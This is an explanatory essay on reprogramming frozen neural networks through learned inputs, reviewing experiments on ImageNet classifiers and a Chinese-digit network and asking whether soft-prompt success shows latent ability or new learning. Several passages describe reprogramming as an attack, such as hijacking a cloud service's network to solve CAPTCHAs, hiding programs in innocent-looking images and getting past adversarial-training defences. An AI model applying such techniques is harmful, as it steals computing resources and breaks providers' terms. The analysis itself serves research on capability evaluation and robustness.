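# Reprogramming frozen neural networks through their inputs, and what it says about soft prompts as elicitation

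## What reprogramming is, and the argument it puts to the test

Reprogramming gets a trained neural network to do a new task without changing its weights, the numbers that its training produced. The experimenter trains only an addition to each input and, in some cases, a way of interpreting the output. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, where they made image classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits. Soft prompts, a closely related method, are now used to adapt language models, and some researchers treat their successes as evidence of what a model could already do. Whether they are right depends on where the new ability comes from.

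### The parts of the scheme

A frozen network is a network whose weights stay fixed while training adjusts something outside it. The task that produced its weights is the source task, and the new one is the target task. The program is the learned content that joins every target input: a fixed pattern of pixels, say, or a few fixed vectors, the same for all examples. The input transformation is the whole rule that turns a target input x into something the frozen network accepts, program included. It may do no more than put a learned frame around a small picture, or it may be a sizeable computation in itself. The output mapping turns the network's outputs into answers to the target task. Together they give

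target answer = output mapping(frozen network(input transformation(x)))

To find a program, the experimenter runs labelled examples of the target task through this chain, measures the error in the final output, and uses backpropagation through the frozen network to adjust only the parts outside it.

*Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), applies the same three-part formula to a much wider family of methods. The input change can enter at the raw input, at the layer where a model turns words into vectors, or deeper inside. The experimenter can add it to the data, place it beside the data, or pass the data through a learned function. Output mappings also vary. A language model that already writes its answers in the right form needs none. A classifier may need a fixed rule, a table that pairs source labels with target labels according to how often they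 coincide, or a trained matrix. A trained matrix from 1,000 source labels to 10 target labels has 10,000 adjustable numbers and is itself a small classifier. The survey's definition adds that the new task should fit the features the network learned in its original training. This addition assumes an answer to the question of where the ability to do the new task comes from, which the formula alone leaves open.

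Unlike reprogramming, fine-tuning changes the network's weights. An ordinary adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged, but it alters one input to produce one wrong answer. A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads a network on many inputs, such as a printed patch that makes a classifier report a toaster whatever else is in view. A program is also the same for every input, but the network's answers must vary with the input and be correct, and the experimenter does not work them out beforehand for new inputs. A program also does not need to be faint.

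Reprogramming is closer to fine-tuning than it looks. Suppose the first layer of a network computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Adding a fixed program P to the input gives W(x + P) + b, which equals Wx + (WP + b). The program therefore has the same effect as changing the bias from b to WP + b, and Elsayed and colleagues describe theirs as "equivalent simply to a first layer bias". In a purely linear model, this would only add the same constant to the output for every x. But deep networks are nonlinear, so a shifted bias can switch units on or off and change the function of x that later layers receive.

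### Elicitation and new learning

Elicitation brings out an ability that the trained weights already contain, while new learning supplies an ability, or the information for it, that they lack. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters in practice, because people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability with little data and computing power, whereas an absent one presents a higher barrier. Test scores do not separate the two cases, since a model can fail before training and improve with more examples whether the ability is latent or absent.

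Donoway and colleagues therefore count information. Their procedure goes through the training examples in order and records, before each update, how many bits the current model would need to encode the correct label. It adds these up and subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

excess description length = total bits during training − (number of examples × bits per fresh example afterwards)

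The remainder is the predictive information the model took from the data. The training was mostly elicitation if this amount is small relative to the improvement, and mostly teaching if it is large. With random labels the measure is near zero, as it should be, because nothing in them would help on new cases. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand, in a different notation, cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that a few bits in a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance. However, the measure depends on the training algorithm, and a low value does not show how the model gets its answers.

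*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a rival definition, based on a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Li and Liu need the word "practically" because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string. Their mathematics covers training that stays close to the original model. Such training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward. A response that appeared once in many samples can therefore become common and look new, while a response with probability zero stays at zero. Li and Liu conclude that a better score alone does not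 show that a model can now produce something it could not reach before.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a simpler distinction. It calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Soft prompts fit this distinction badly because they are prompts that have to be trained.

### Soft prompts and the argument from them

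A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed before the text's vectors. Their values are learned in training and need not match the vector of any real word. Prefix tuning is the wider family of methods that learn such vectors, at the first layer or at every layer. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze T5, a Google language model, and trained only soft prompts for SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. On the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, prompts of 100 vectors performed as well as training every weight, and even a single vector gave strong results.

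Findings like this invite a conclusion. It is part of the case for soft prompts as a measuring tool, which Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, prefers to methods that alter a model's internals and so might add abilities. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) has the conclusion in its title. Written out, the argument runs:

1. No weight of the model changed.
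2. The learned input is small.
3. With the learned input in place, the model now succeeds at the task.
4. So the ability was already there.

Step 1 is true by construction, but it implies less than it seems to. In the first layer, adding a program to the input can be algebraically exactly equivalent to changing the bias, which would count as fine-tuning. The network is still the same function of its full input, but it is now a different function of x alone.

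Step 2 needs a standard of comparison. Five vectors for the largest T5 contain 20,480 numbers, very few compared with the model's 11 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, though, they take up 80 kilobytes, which could in principle hold more than 600,000 yes-or-no labels. Trained parameters rarely store close to that maximum, but Lester and colleagues say that a soft prompt can "condense the signal from a full labeled dataset", so information from the training examples does get into the prompt.

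The number of trained values is still some evidence of whether a model already had a skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a model can close up to half of the gap between the untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one. That is probably too few numbers to hold a new skill. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a more careful measure, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given performance with the model's help. A few kilobytes were enough for strong performance on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. This length needs to be compared with the length the same task would need without the model, because a learned input can be tiny compared with the model and still contain most of what a simple task requires.

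A score on fresh examples can establish step 3 experimentally. But the phrase "the model succeeds" is imprecise, because it is the whole chain that succeeds, including the input transformation and the output mapping. The untrained-network control partly addresses this problem by repeating the adaptation on the same architecture with random weights. Whatever score the random network reaches is possible without any prior training.

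The inference to step 4 is the weakest part. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) gives a common view in its favour, that prompt tuning works only if the new task is close enough to the model's original training data for the weights to contain the necessary circuits. Even if that is right, having the circuits for a task is different from having the ability to do it. A processor has the circuits for every program it can run, but that doesn't mean the programs were in it when it left the factory.

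The robot experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* don't fit its title well, for a similar reason. A soft prompt placed only at the start of a frozen robot-control model's input succeeded 1.7% of the time. When the prompt also reached the module that produces the movements, it matched or beat LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, on the two tasks that the original model could barely do. According to the paper's summary, a frozen model may need to be "asked or corrected". Correcting a model sounds much more like teaching it something new than asking it does, even if the model's own competence sets a limit, as the paper also holds.

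### One unit, two functions

For example, a single artificial neuron might take two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, plus a third input, t, and fire when x1 + x2 + t is above 0. The weights on x1 and x2 are both 1 and stay frozen, and t is the program.

| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | Fires when t = −0.5? | Fires when t = −1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

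With t = −0.5 the unit computes OR, and with t = −1.5 it computes AND. Suppose the unit learned OR in training, and someone later used labelled examples of AND to find the value −1.5. Did the unit already "know" AND?

If an ability counts as latent whenever some input brings it out, the answer is yes. But then step 4 of the argument only restates step 3, and we learn nothing about the unit's training.

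Under Li and Liu's definition, whether the new t created the unit's ability to compute AND depends on the budget. If t must stay at −0.5, the unit always fires on the input (1, 0), so AND is out of reach and the new t created it. If the budget allows a few tries at other values of t, AND was within reach from the start. Li and Liu accept that reach is relative to a budget, but they were writing about language models, and their definition doesn't specify a budget for this unit.

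Counting information supports elicitation less than it first seems to. Varying t lets the unit compute four functions: always on, OR, AND and always off. Two labelled examples, "no" for 1, 0 and "yes" for 1, 1, are enough to single out AND. This matches Donoway and colleagues' description of elicitation, in which examples pick one rule from a small set the model already holds. But there are only 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, so four bits would specify any of them without the unit. The program supplied two of those bits, half of the total, and the unit saved the other two.

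Training on OR gives a unit part of what it needs to compute AND. Suppose the weights w1 and w2 can be any numbers. To compute OR, the unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be above 0, and it must fire when either input is 1, so both weights must be positive. AND also requires only two positive weights and a suitable t, so every unit that has learned OR can compute AND after a change of t alone. About one in four untrained units can do the same, because their weights are positive or negative at random. Training on OR made both inputs count in favour of firing, and t set how many inputs must be on. By the definitions of elicitation and new learning given above, AND was partly elicited and partly supplied.

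Four things can contribute to solving a target task, and this unit has all of them: trained weights, an architecture, a learned input and an output mapping. The trained weights supply the two positive signs. The architecture, a sum followed by a threshold, explains why some untrained units can also compute AND. It also rules out "exactly one input is on", which no choice of weights and t can produce. The learned input supplies t, but a more flexible input transformation could solve the whole task by computing "exactly one" itself and passing the answer to the unit as x1, with x2 set to 0. If the experimenter may also choose an output mapping that reads silence as "yes" and firing as "no", untrained units with two negative weights can compute AND too, which raises the share of untrained units that can do it from a quarter to a half.

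## ImageNet classifiers that count squares and read digits

For a single neuron with two inputs, we can list every function that a program can select. Nobody can do that for an image classifier with millions of weights, so researchers have to rely on experiments. Elsayed and colleagues ran the first ones on six classifiers with trained weights from a public library. Three belong to the Inception family and three to the ResNet family. All six had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels, such as "ostrich" or "white shark". They are convolutional, which means their layers slide small filters across the image and respond to the same local patterns wherever these occur. They label 76 to 80% of photographs correctly.

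The target tasks were counting white squares, reading handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and sorting small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes such as ships, dogs and trucks.

Elsayed and colleagues presented their method as an attack. Someone with the weights of a cloud photo service's network could make the service solve the image CAPTCHAs that keep spammers from opening accounts. This would steal computing power and might use the service in a way its provider forbids. Shepherd, who reviewed the paper in a guest post on a computer-security blog, notes that they also hid programs inside ordinary-looking images.

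### One picture of squares, from pixels to answer

A picture with three squares, for example, is 36 by 36 pixels with three colour channels. Each square is white with a black frame, measures 9 by 9 pixels, and can appear in any of 16 positions. The network expects an image of 299 by 299 pixels, so the small picture goes in the centre, where it takes up about 1.4% of the area, and the program fills the rest.

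The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array the size of the full image, and training adjusts its numbers. M is a mask, with 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the program is zero in the centre. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of pixel values the networks expect. If X is the small picture padded with zeros to full size, the network receives X + P, which is the picture with the program as a frame around it. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask to make the programs easier to look at, but a program could also cover the picture itself.

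The network returns a probability for each of its 1,000 labels. Elsayed and colleagues fixed the output mapping beforehand, without regard to what the labels mean. The first ImageNet label stands for one square, the second for two, and so on up to ten, so "white shark" means three and "ostrich" means ten. If "white shark" gets the highest probability for our picture, the answer is correct.

Training looks for the W that minimises

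−log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is 6.9 if "white shark" has a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The second term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, multiplied by a small constant λ, here 0.01. It discourages large values in W, which reduces overfitting. The optimiser was Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately. For the Inception networks, each step used 200 pictures, and training ran for 100,000 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and shrank by 4% every two passes through the data. After training, the frozen network does nearly all of the computing, and the experimenter only adds the stored program to a new picture and looks up what the resulting label stands for.

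A successful program must take probability away from the other 990 labels and make the choice among the remaining ten depend on the picture. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post from July 2018, repeated the digit experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller network, and got 96.8% with ten arbitrary labels. The same program failed at both tasks on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, which labeled almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle". Other ResNets gave similar results. A program is evidently fitted to one set of weights. That alone doesn't tell us whether the weights' training matters, because a program fitted to random weights would presumably not transfer either.

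### Results on the three tasks

The accuracies below, in per cent, are for test images, apart from the first column, which gives each network's accuracy on its source task.

| Network | ImageNet | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 62.1 |
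| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 58.6 |

Counting squares is easier than it sounds, though it looks like the most impressive result because nobody trained these networks to count. Each square changes the total brightness of the picture by the same amount, so the number of squares, s, can be calculated from the sum of the pixels. If the label for k squares gets the score k × s − k²/2, the correct label always has the highest score. With three squares, for example, the labels for two, three and four score 4, 4.5 and 4. These scores are weighted sums of pixels plus constants, so a classifier with no hidden layers can count squares without error.

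The test was also lenient, because most of its pictures had probably come up in training. One to ten identical squares in 16 positions can form only 58,650 different pictures. Elsayed and colleagues tested each program on 100,000 random pictures, which must have included many repeats, and training on the Inception networks involved 20 million presentations. The counting result shows that a frame can control a network's outputs very precisely, but it is poor evidence that the networks had a latent ability to count.

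MNIST has separate test images, and the programs did about as well on those as on the training images (97.5% on test and 97.8% on training for Inception V3), so memorising examples can't explain their accuracy. The program could still have supplied much of the ability, because a frame around a 28-by-28 digit contains 265,851 adjustable numbers. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) trained a complete digit classifier with 199,210 parameters. They also tried letting training move the classifier's weights from their random starting values along only a limited number of random directions. About 750 directions were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of normal training, and the program has some 350 times as many adjustable numbers as that.

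Elsayed and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to expect that reprogramming can work. The comparison isn't direct, since each of those 750 directions changes weights throughout the network, whereas a program acts only through the input. Still, the argument that an ability was already latent because the weights were frozen assumes that the learned input is small. For ImageNet classifiers that read digits, the learned input is small relative to the network but not relative to the task.

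On CIFAR-10 the programs reached 59 to 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Elsayed and colleagues compare these scores with those of fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel and the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. They cite *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015), whose fully connected networks scored 57 to 70% on CIFAR-10, depending on design and training. Adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images raised these networks' score to 79%, about 10 points below a well-trained convolutional network.

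An attacker could do about as well by training a fully connected network, but he would have to run it himself, while a reprogrammed network does most of the work on someone else's computer. The comparison complicates the question of elicitation, because the six networks are convolutional and had already learned to recognise dogs, ships and trucks in photographs. Even so, when reprogrammed, they did no better on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected network can do with no built-in assumptions about image structure and trained only on CIFAR-10.

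So the programs probably brought out only part of what the weights contained. The photographs were tiny compared with the ones the networks had learned from, and the fixed output mapping ignored the labels the networks already had for trucks and dogs. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 61.8% to 67.6% by matching ImageNet labels to the CIFAR-10 classes they most often coincided with. Inception V3 got only 73% even on its training images, so overfitting wasn't the main obstacle. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether better programs exist that the optimiser failed to find. Either way, a mediocre score after reprogramming is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

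The choice of architecture seems to matter as well. On CIFAR-10, every Inception network beat every ResNet by 4 to 11 points, although their ImageNet accuracies are all within 5 points of each other. The programs for ResNets also tend to have a coarser texture than those for Inception networks. But training used smaller batches for the ResNets, so the comparison of scores isn't quite fair.

A seventh network, an Inception V3, had gone through adversarial training, a standard defence in which every batch of training images includes adversarial examples so that the network learns to resist them. A program still made it read digits with 97.5% accuracy, practically the same as the ordinary Inception V3. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the defence fails because it prepares a network for faint changes that cause particular mistakes, whereas a program can be plainly visible and is designed to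 make the network perform an entirely new task.

More recent work uses this vulnerability constructively. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that reprogramming an adversarially trained network, instead of an ordinary one, can make the resulting classifier harder to fool. A property acquired in the original training can therefore carry over to the target task, which is some evidence that the trained weights contribute more than raw computing power.

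### Why a linear model is not enough

In a linear model, a program acts like a changed bias and only adds a constant to the output. Elsayed and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Write the small picture x and the program θ one after the other as a single long vector. The model's weights then fall into two groups, v for the picture and u for the program, and the output is

v · x + u · θ

The second term is the same for every picture, so the outputs for two pictures x and x′ differ by v · (x − x′), which doesn't depend on θ. The program can shift the model towards one answer or another by the same amount for every picture, but it can't change the order in which the model ranks pictures or how much each feature counts.

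The neuron that changed from OR to AND is consistent with the proof. The program t shifted the sum by the same amount for all four inputs, and only the threshold applied afterwards turned that shift into a different function. A program for a linear classifier can move the cut-off in the same way, and for some pairs of tasks that is enough.

A linear model is not enough for counting squares with arbitrary labels. For the correct label to score highest at each count, each label's score must rise faster with the number of squares than the previous label's score. In a linear model, the frozen weights determine how fast each score rises, and no program can change that. If the ten labels are randomly ordered by how fast their scores rise, the chance that they are in the required order is about 1 in 3.6 million.

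Nonlinear units remove this restriction. Most units in these networks compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs, so they output zero when the sum is negative. For example, two such units might receive the same number x, between −1 and 1. One computes max(0, x + a) and the other max(0, −x + b), where the program sets a and b. The next layer adds the results.

- With a = 1 and b = −1, the second unit is silent for every x, and the output is x + 1, which rises with x.
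- With a = −1 and b = 1, the first unit is silent, and the output is 1 − x, which falls as x rises.

The weights are the same in both cases, but the program has reversed the effect of x. Without the max, the sum would be a + b and x would have no effect. In a full network, this switching determines which of the features the network computes from the picture reach later layers. The features come from the frozen weights, so a program can't let through a feature that no unit computes, although it can combine existing ones in ways the source task never required.

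In the ImageNet networks, this selection happens mostly in later layers. First-layer filters cover only a few pixels each, and the mask keeps the program out of the centre. A first-layer unit covering the middle of a digit therefore receives nothing from the frame, and its response depends only on the digit and the trained weights. At this stage, only units at the border combine the picture with the frame. Units in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image, so more of them combine the two.

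Elsayed and colleagues also speculate about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker might need to find inputs for only a few simple operations, such as raising a counter, lowering it, and shifting attention when it reaches zero, and could then combine them into almost any program. If that worked, a network's success at a new task would reveal very little about its training, because the attacker could program it to do the task regardless of what it was trained to do.

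### Digits with scrambled pixels

Networks trained on photographs learn to detect edges and curves, and digits consist of strokes, so the success on MNIST might depend on this resemblance. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by moving the pixels of the digits to random positions, using the same rearrangement for every image because otherwise there would be little left to learn. To a person, a scrambled 7 looks like noise. They put the scrambled digits in the centre of the frame as before and trained a new program. Inception V3 classified about 97% of them correctly, almost as many as with ordinary digits. Elsayed and colleagues infer that reprogramming works even when the new data are unrelated to the original data, and that transferred knowledge about images therefore can't fully explain its success.

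Scrambled digits are not hard to classify, which limits how much this result proves. A fixed rearrangement of the pixels destroys no information, and it doesn't affect the accuracy of many simple methods. The web page *THE MNIST DATABASE* lists a linear classifier that gets 88% of unscrambled digits right, and a method that gets 95% by giving each new digit the label of the most similar training examples. The linear classifier adds up weighted pixels, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The second method compares images pixel by pixel, and the result is the same if both images are rearranged in the same way. Both methods would therefore do exactly as well on scrambled digits.

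Even convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, can cope. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained networks from scratch on ordinary and on scrambled images, with these test accuracies in per cent:

| Images | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
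| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

Scrambling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on digits by just over one percentage point. The reprogrammed Inception V3 reached about 97%, slightly below both of Ivan's networks and about two points above a comparison with similar examples.

The result with scrambled digits shows that reprogramming can work on an easy task even when the pictures don't resemble photographs. The programs for ordinary digits may still have used edge and curve detectors. Reprogramming could rely on those detectors for ordinary digits and on something cruder for scrambled ones, yet score nearly the same on both, because even a crude solution to such an easy task is almost perfect.

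Similar accuracy on two tasks can also conceal a large difference in how much had to be learned in training. Li and colleagues measured this for a small convolutional network with their method of limited directions. The network needed 290 directions for ordinary digits and 1,400 for scrambled ones, while a fully connected network needed about 750 for both. If a similar measurement showed that reprogramming needs much smaller programs for ordinary digits than for scrambled ones, then the programs must be using some of what the network had already learned about images.

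CIFAR-10 would be a stricter test than MNIST, since scrambling the pixels lowered the accuracy of Ivan's convolutional network by more than 30 points there. If a reprogrammed Inception V3 still got close to 69% on scrambled photographs, its score on ordinary ones would depend little on what it had learned from ImageNet. A steep fall would suggest that it depended on that learning more heavily. The 69% alone can't settle the question, because the best fully connected network that Lin and colleagues trained without extra copies of the images reached 70%, and pixel order makes no difference to such a network.

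The scrambled digits do show that the learned input can supply information the trained weights lack. The rearrangement was random and had no connection with the photographs in ImageNet, so the weights can't contain anything about it. The output mapping was fixed before training began, and only the learned input changed during training. Everything specific to the scrambled digits, such as which scattered pixels tend to be bright in a 7, must therefore have been learned from the labelled examples and stored in that input.

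Ordinary digits leave more room for elicitation. If Inception V3 already responded to each of the ten digits in a distinct way, a program would only have to match the ten kinds of response to ten labels, which takes about 22 bits to specify. These experiments don't show how close the network was to that state.

For scrambled digits, the frozen network must contribute something more general. It computes many functions of the central pixels, and the program selects and combines those that separate the classes. A network with random weights also computes many functions, but Elsayed and colleagues think training on photographs provides better ones, because most of the random networks they tried did far worse on ordinary digits.

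## A Chinese-digit network that could not be made to read Arabic digits

*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) reports a failed attempt to reprogram a network that reads Chinese digits to read Arabic ones. The researchers trained CWNet, a small network with four convolutional layers and ten outputs, on handwritten Chinese digits. They then froze it and trained a frame-shaped program to make it read the handwritten Arabic digits of MNIST. It got 19.1% of them right, where guessing gives 10%, and changing the training settings didn't help. AlexNet, the older ImageNet classifier that failed with a program made for ResNet-18, reached 90.1% with a program of its own. CWNet's failure is unexpected if programs bring out abilities that a network already has, because a network that reads one kind of handwritten digit should then be easy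 to reprogram to read another.

The failure surprised Zheng and colleagues because both tasks are digit recognition, and they had picked this pair as the easier case. The outputs also had matching meanings, since an Arabic 1 had to trigger the output for the Chinese 1. But the digits have different shapes. For example, the Chinese 1 is a single horizontal stroke, while the Arabic 1 is roughly vertical.

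### Closeness of tasks across the experiments

To find out what does predict success, Zheng and colleagues ran fourteen reprogramming tasks with CWNet, AlexNet and EfficientNet, a more recent image classifier. The images came from ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HCL2000, a collection of handwritten Chinese characters that supplied the Chinese digits. For each task they trained the program on 5,000 images, used another 5,000 to choose the best version, and tested it on 1,000 more. The fixed output mapping again used the first ten source labels. Four of the tasks used untrained networks, which scored between 9 and 29%. These are the other ten, with accuracies in per cent:

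| Source task | Target task | Network | Without program | With program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 5.3 | 98.1 |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 2.5 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 14.3 | 90.6 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 11.6 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet | 10.2 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3 | 46.0 |
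| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 12.8 | 49.1 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 9.5 | 45.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 9.9 | 21.8 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 9.9 | 19.1 |

Similarity between the original and new tasks predicts these results poorly. Networks trained on photographs read Chinese digits almost perfectly, far better than networks trained on Arabic digits did, but they did only moderately well on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs. Similarity also can't explain why going from Arabic to Chinese digits gave 45 to 49% accuracy while going from Chinese to Arabic gave about 20%, since it is the same in both directions. For image classifiers, then, a close original task is neither necessary nor sufficient, which counts against the view that a learned input works only when the new task lies close to the original training data.

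The view also has a mathematical version. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, describe an earlier theorem showing that the error on the target task is at most roughly the error on the source task plus a distance between the two datasets. They consider its approximations too rough to explain how reprogramming works.

Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that the alignment of source and target makes no practical difference. They measure alignment by the accuracy in their "without program" column, where the target images have only zeros around them. This measure is narrow because it depends on an arbitrary pairing of labels. It also varied only between 2.5% and 14.3%, so it had little chance of correlating with anything.

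### The first-order account

Zheng and colleagues propose that success depends on how the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, responds to small changes in the frame. For image i, let gᵢ be the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the frame, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. If the program δ is small, the loss for this image changes by about δ · gᵢ. Averaged over all n images, this gives

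L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g, where g = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

Each number in the program must lie between −1 and 1. To make δ · g as low as possible, δ should be −1 wherever g is positive and 1 wherever g is negative, so the best program is −sign(g). Each number then contributes −|gⱼ|, and the loss falls by

‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

where the sum now runs over the entries of the average gradient. If g is (0.3, −0.1), for instance, the best program is (−1, 1) and the loss falls by 0.4. This sum is called the L1 norm. The argument extends one that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, made for adversarial examples. A program has to serve all images at once, not just one, so what counts is the average gradient, and gradients from different images can cancel.

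The alignment measure r gives the share that survives the averaging:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of the ‖gᵢ‖₁)

Here it is for three pairs of gradients:

| First gradient | Second gradient | Average | ‖g‖₁ | Average of the two norms | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1, −3) | (1.5, −2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −1.5) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

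In the first pair, the same change to each number helps both images, so nothing cancels. In the last pair, any change that helps one image hurts the other equally. The gradients in the middle pair are at right angles, but r is only 0.67 because they have opposite signs for the first number. This corrects a slip in the paper, which states that r equals 1 whenever the gradients are at right angles. For r to equal 1, no two images' gradients can have opposite signs in any entry.

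### Larger frames

More pixels help because ‖g‖₁ is a sum with one term for every number in the program. Zheng and colleagues expect it to grow in proportion to the size of the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who consider single images, find that it grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the input size. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights on each one, so each pixel has less influence. Both results can be right, because enlarging the frame around a digit in one frozen network adds terms without changing the weights, while networks built for larger images usually start with smaller weights.

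Zheng and colleagues varied the frame in networks trained on ImageNet, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Target task | Network | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 89.9 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Chinese digits | AlexNet | 88.4 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| MNIST | EfficientNet | 70.6 | 84.0 | 90.6 |
| MNIST | AlexNet | 76.5 | 84.6 | 90.1 |

The correlation between accuracy and frame width is 0.61 (p = 0.04). The largest frame around an MNIST digit has about 15 times as many pixels as the smallest and raises accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Elsayed and colleagues likewise found that very small programs could still make Inception V3 read digits, but less accurately. Frame size affects accuracy much less than the choice of source task does. The smallest frame on the AlexNet trained on photographs beat the program for the AlexNet trained on Chinese digits by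 more than 50 points.

### Alignment before and after reprogramming

Across all fourteen tasks, r measured after reprogramming correlates with accuracy at 0.98. It was 19 to 21% in the four tasks with accuracies above 90%, 9 to 14% in the four with middling accuracies, and about 5% in the two failed Chinese-to-Arabic tasks.

When r is measured before reprogramming, it has no significant correlation with accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to two outliers, and without them the correlation would be about 0.87. But those outliers are the two Chinese-to-Arabic tasks, whose failures the account was meant to explain. Their gradient alignment was 92% before reprogramming, while no other task exceeded 29%.

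A likely reason is that without a program, a network tends to put all the padded images into one class or a few. Both Chinese-digit networks scored 9.9% at this stage, about what a network gets by giving every digit the same label. Suppose a network gives one label a probability of 0.91 for every image and the other nine 0.01 each. Its average loss is then about 4.15. Making all ten labels equally probable would lower the loss on most images and bring the average down to 2.30. The gradients can therefore agree strongly on a change that does nothing to help the network tell one digit from another.

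Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that neither version of the measure is very useful. Alignment before reprogramming did not significantly predict accuracy. Alignment afterwards did correlate with accuracy, but they call this "unsurprising", and by then one can measure the accuracy directly.

Another reason to discount the correlation of 0.98 is that success can itself raise r. If the gradients of 1,000 test images were unrelated and similar in size, with random signs, r would be roughly 1/√1000, or 3%. But once a program works, most images have almost no gradient, because a confident correct answer leaves little to improve. If only 20 images still had sizeable gradients, r would be about 1/√20, or 22%, even if those 20 were unrelated. That is close to the values for the most successful tasks. This probably isn't the whole explanation. The MNIST programs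 on ImageNet networks left nearly 100 errors per 1,000 images, which would give an r of only about 10%, but the measured values were 19 and 20%.

The approximation is also reliable only for small programs or for networks whose loss curves little, and these programs could use the full range of pixel values. The starting gradient describes only the beginning of training, which changed each number by 0.005 at a time and recalculated the gradient after every batch of 50 images, for 10,000 steps in total.

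### A linear loss in a nonlinear network

The account may seem to clash with the proof that a program can't change how a linear model ranks its inputs, since it treats the loss as linear and still predicts success. The loss is linear only in the program, however, and every image has its own gradient. The pair of units used earlier to explain nonlinearity can illustrate this. The output is

max(0, x + a) + max(0, −x + b)

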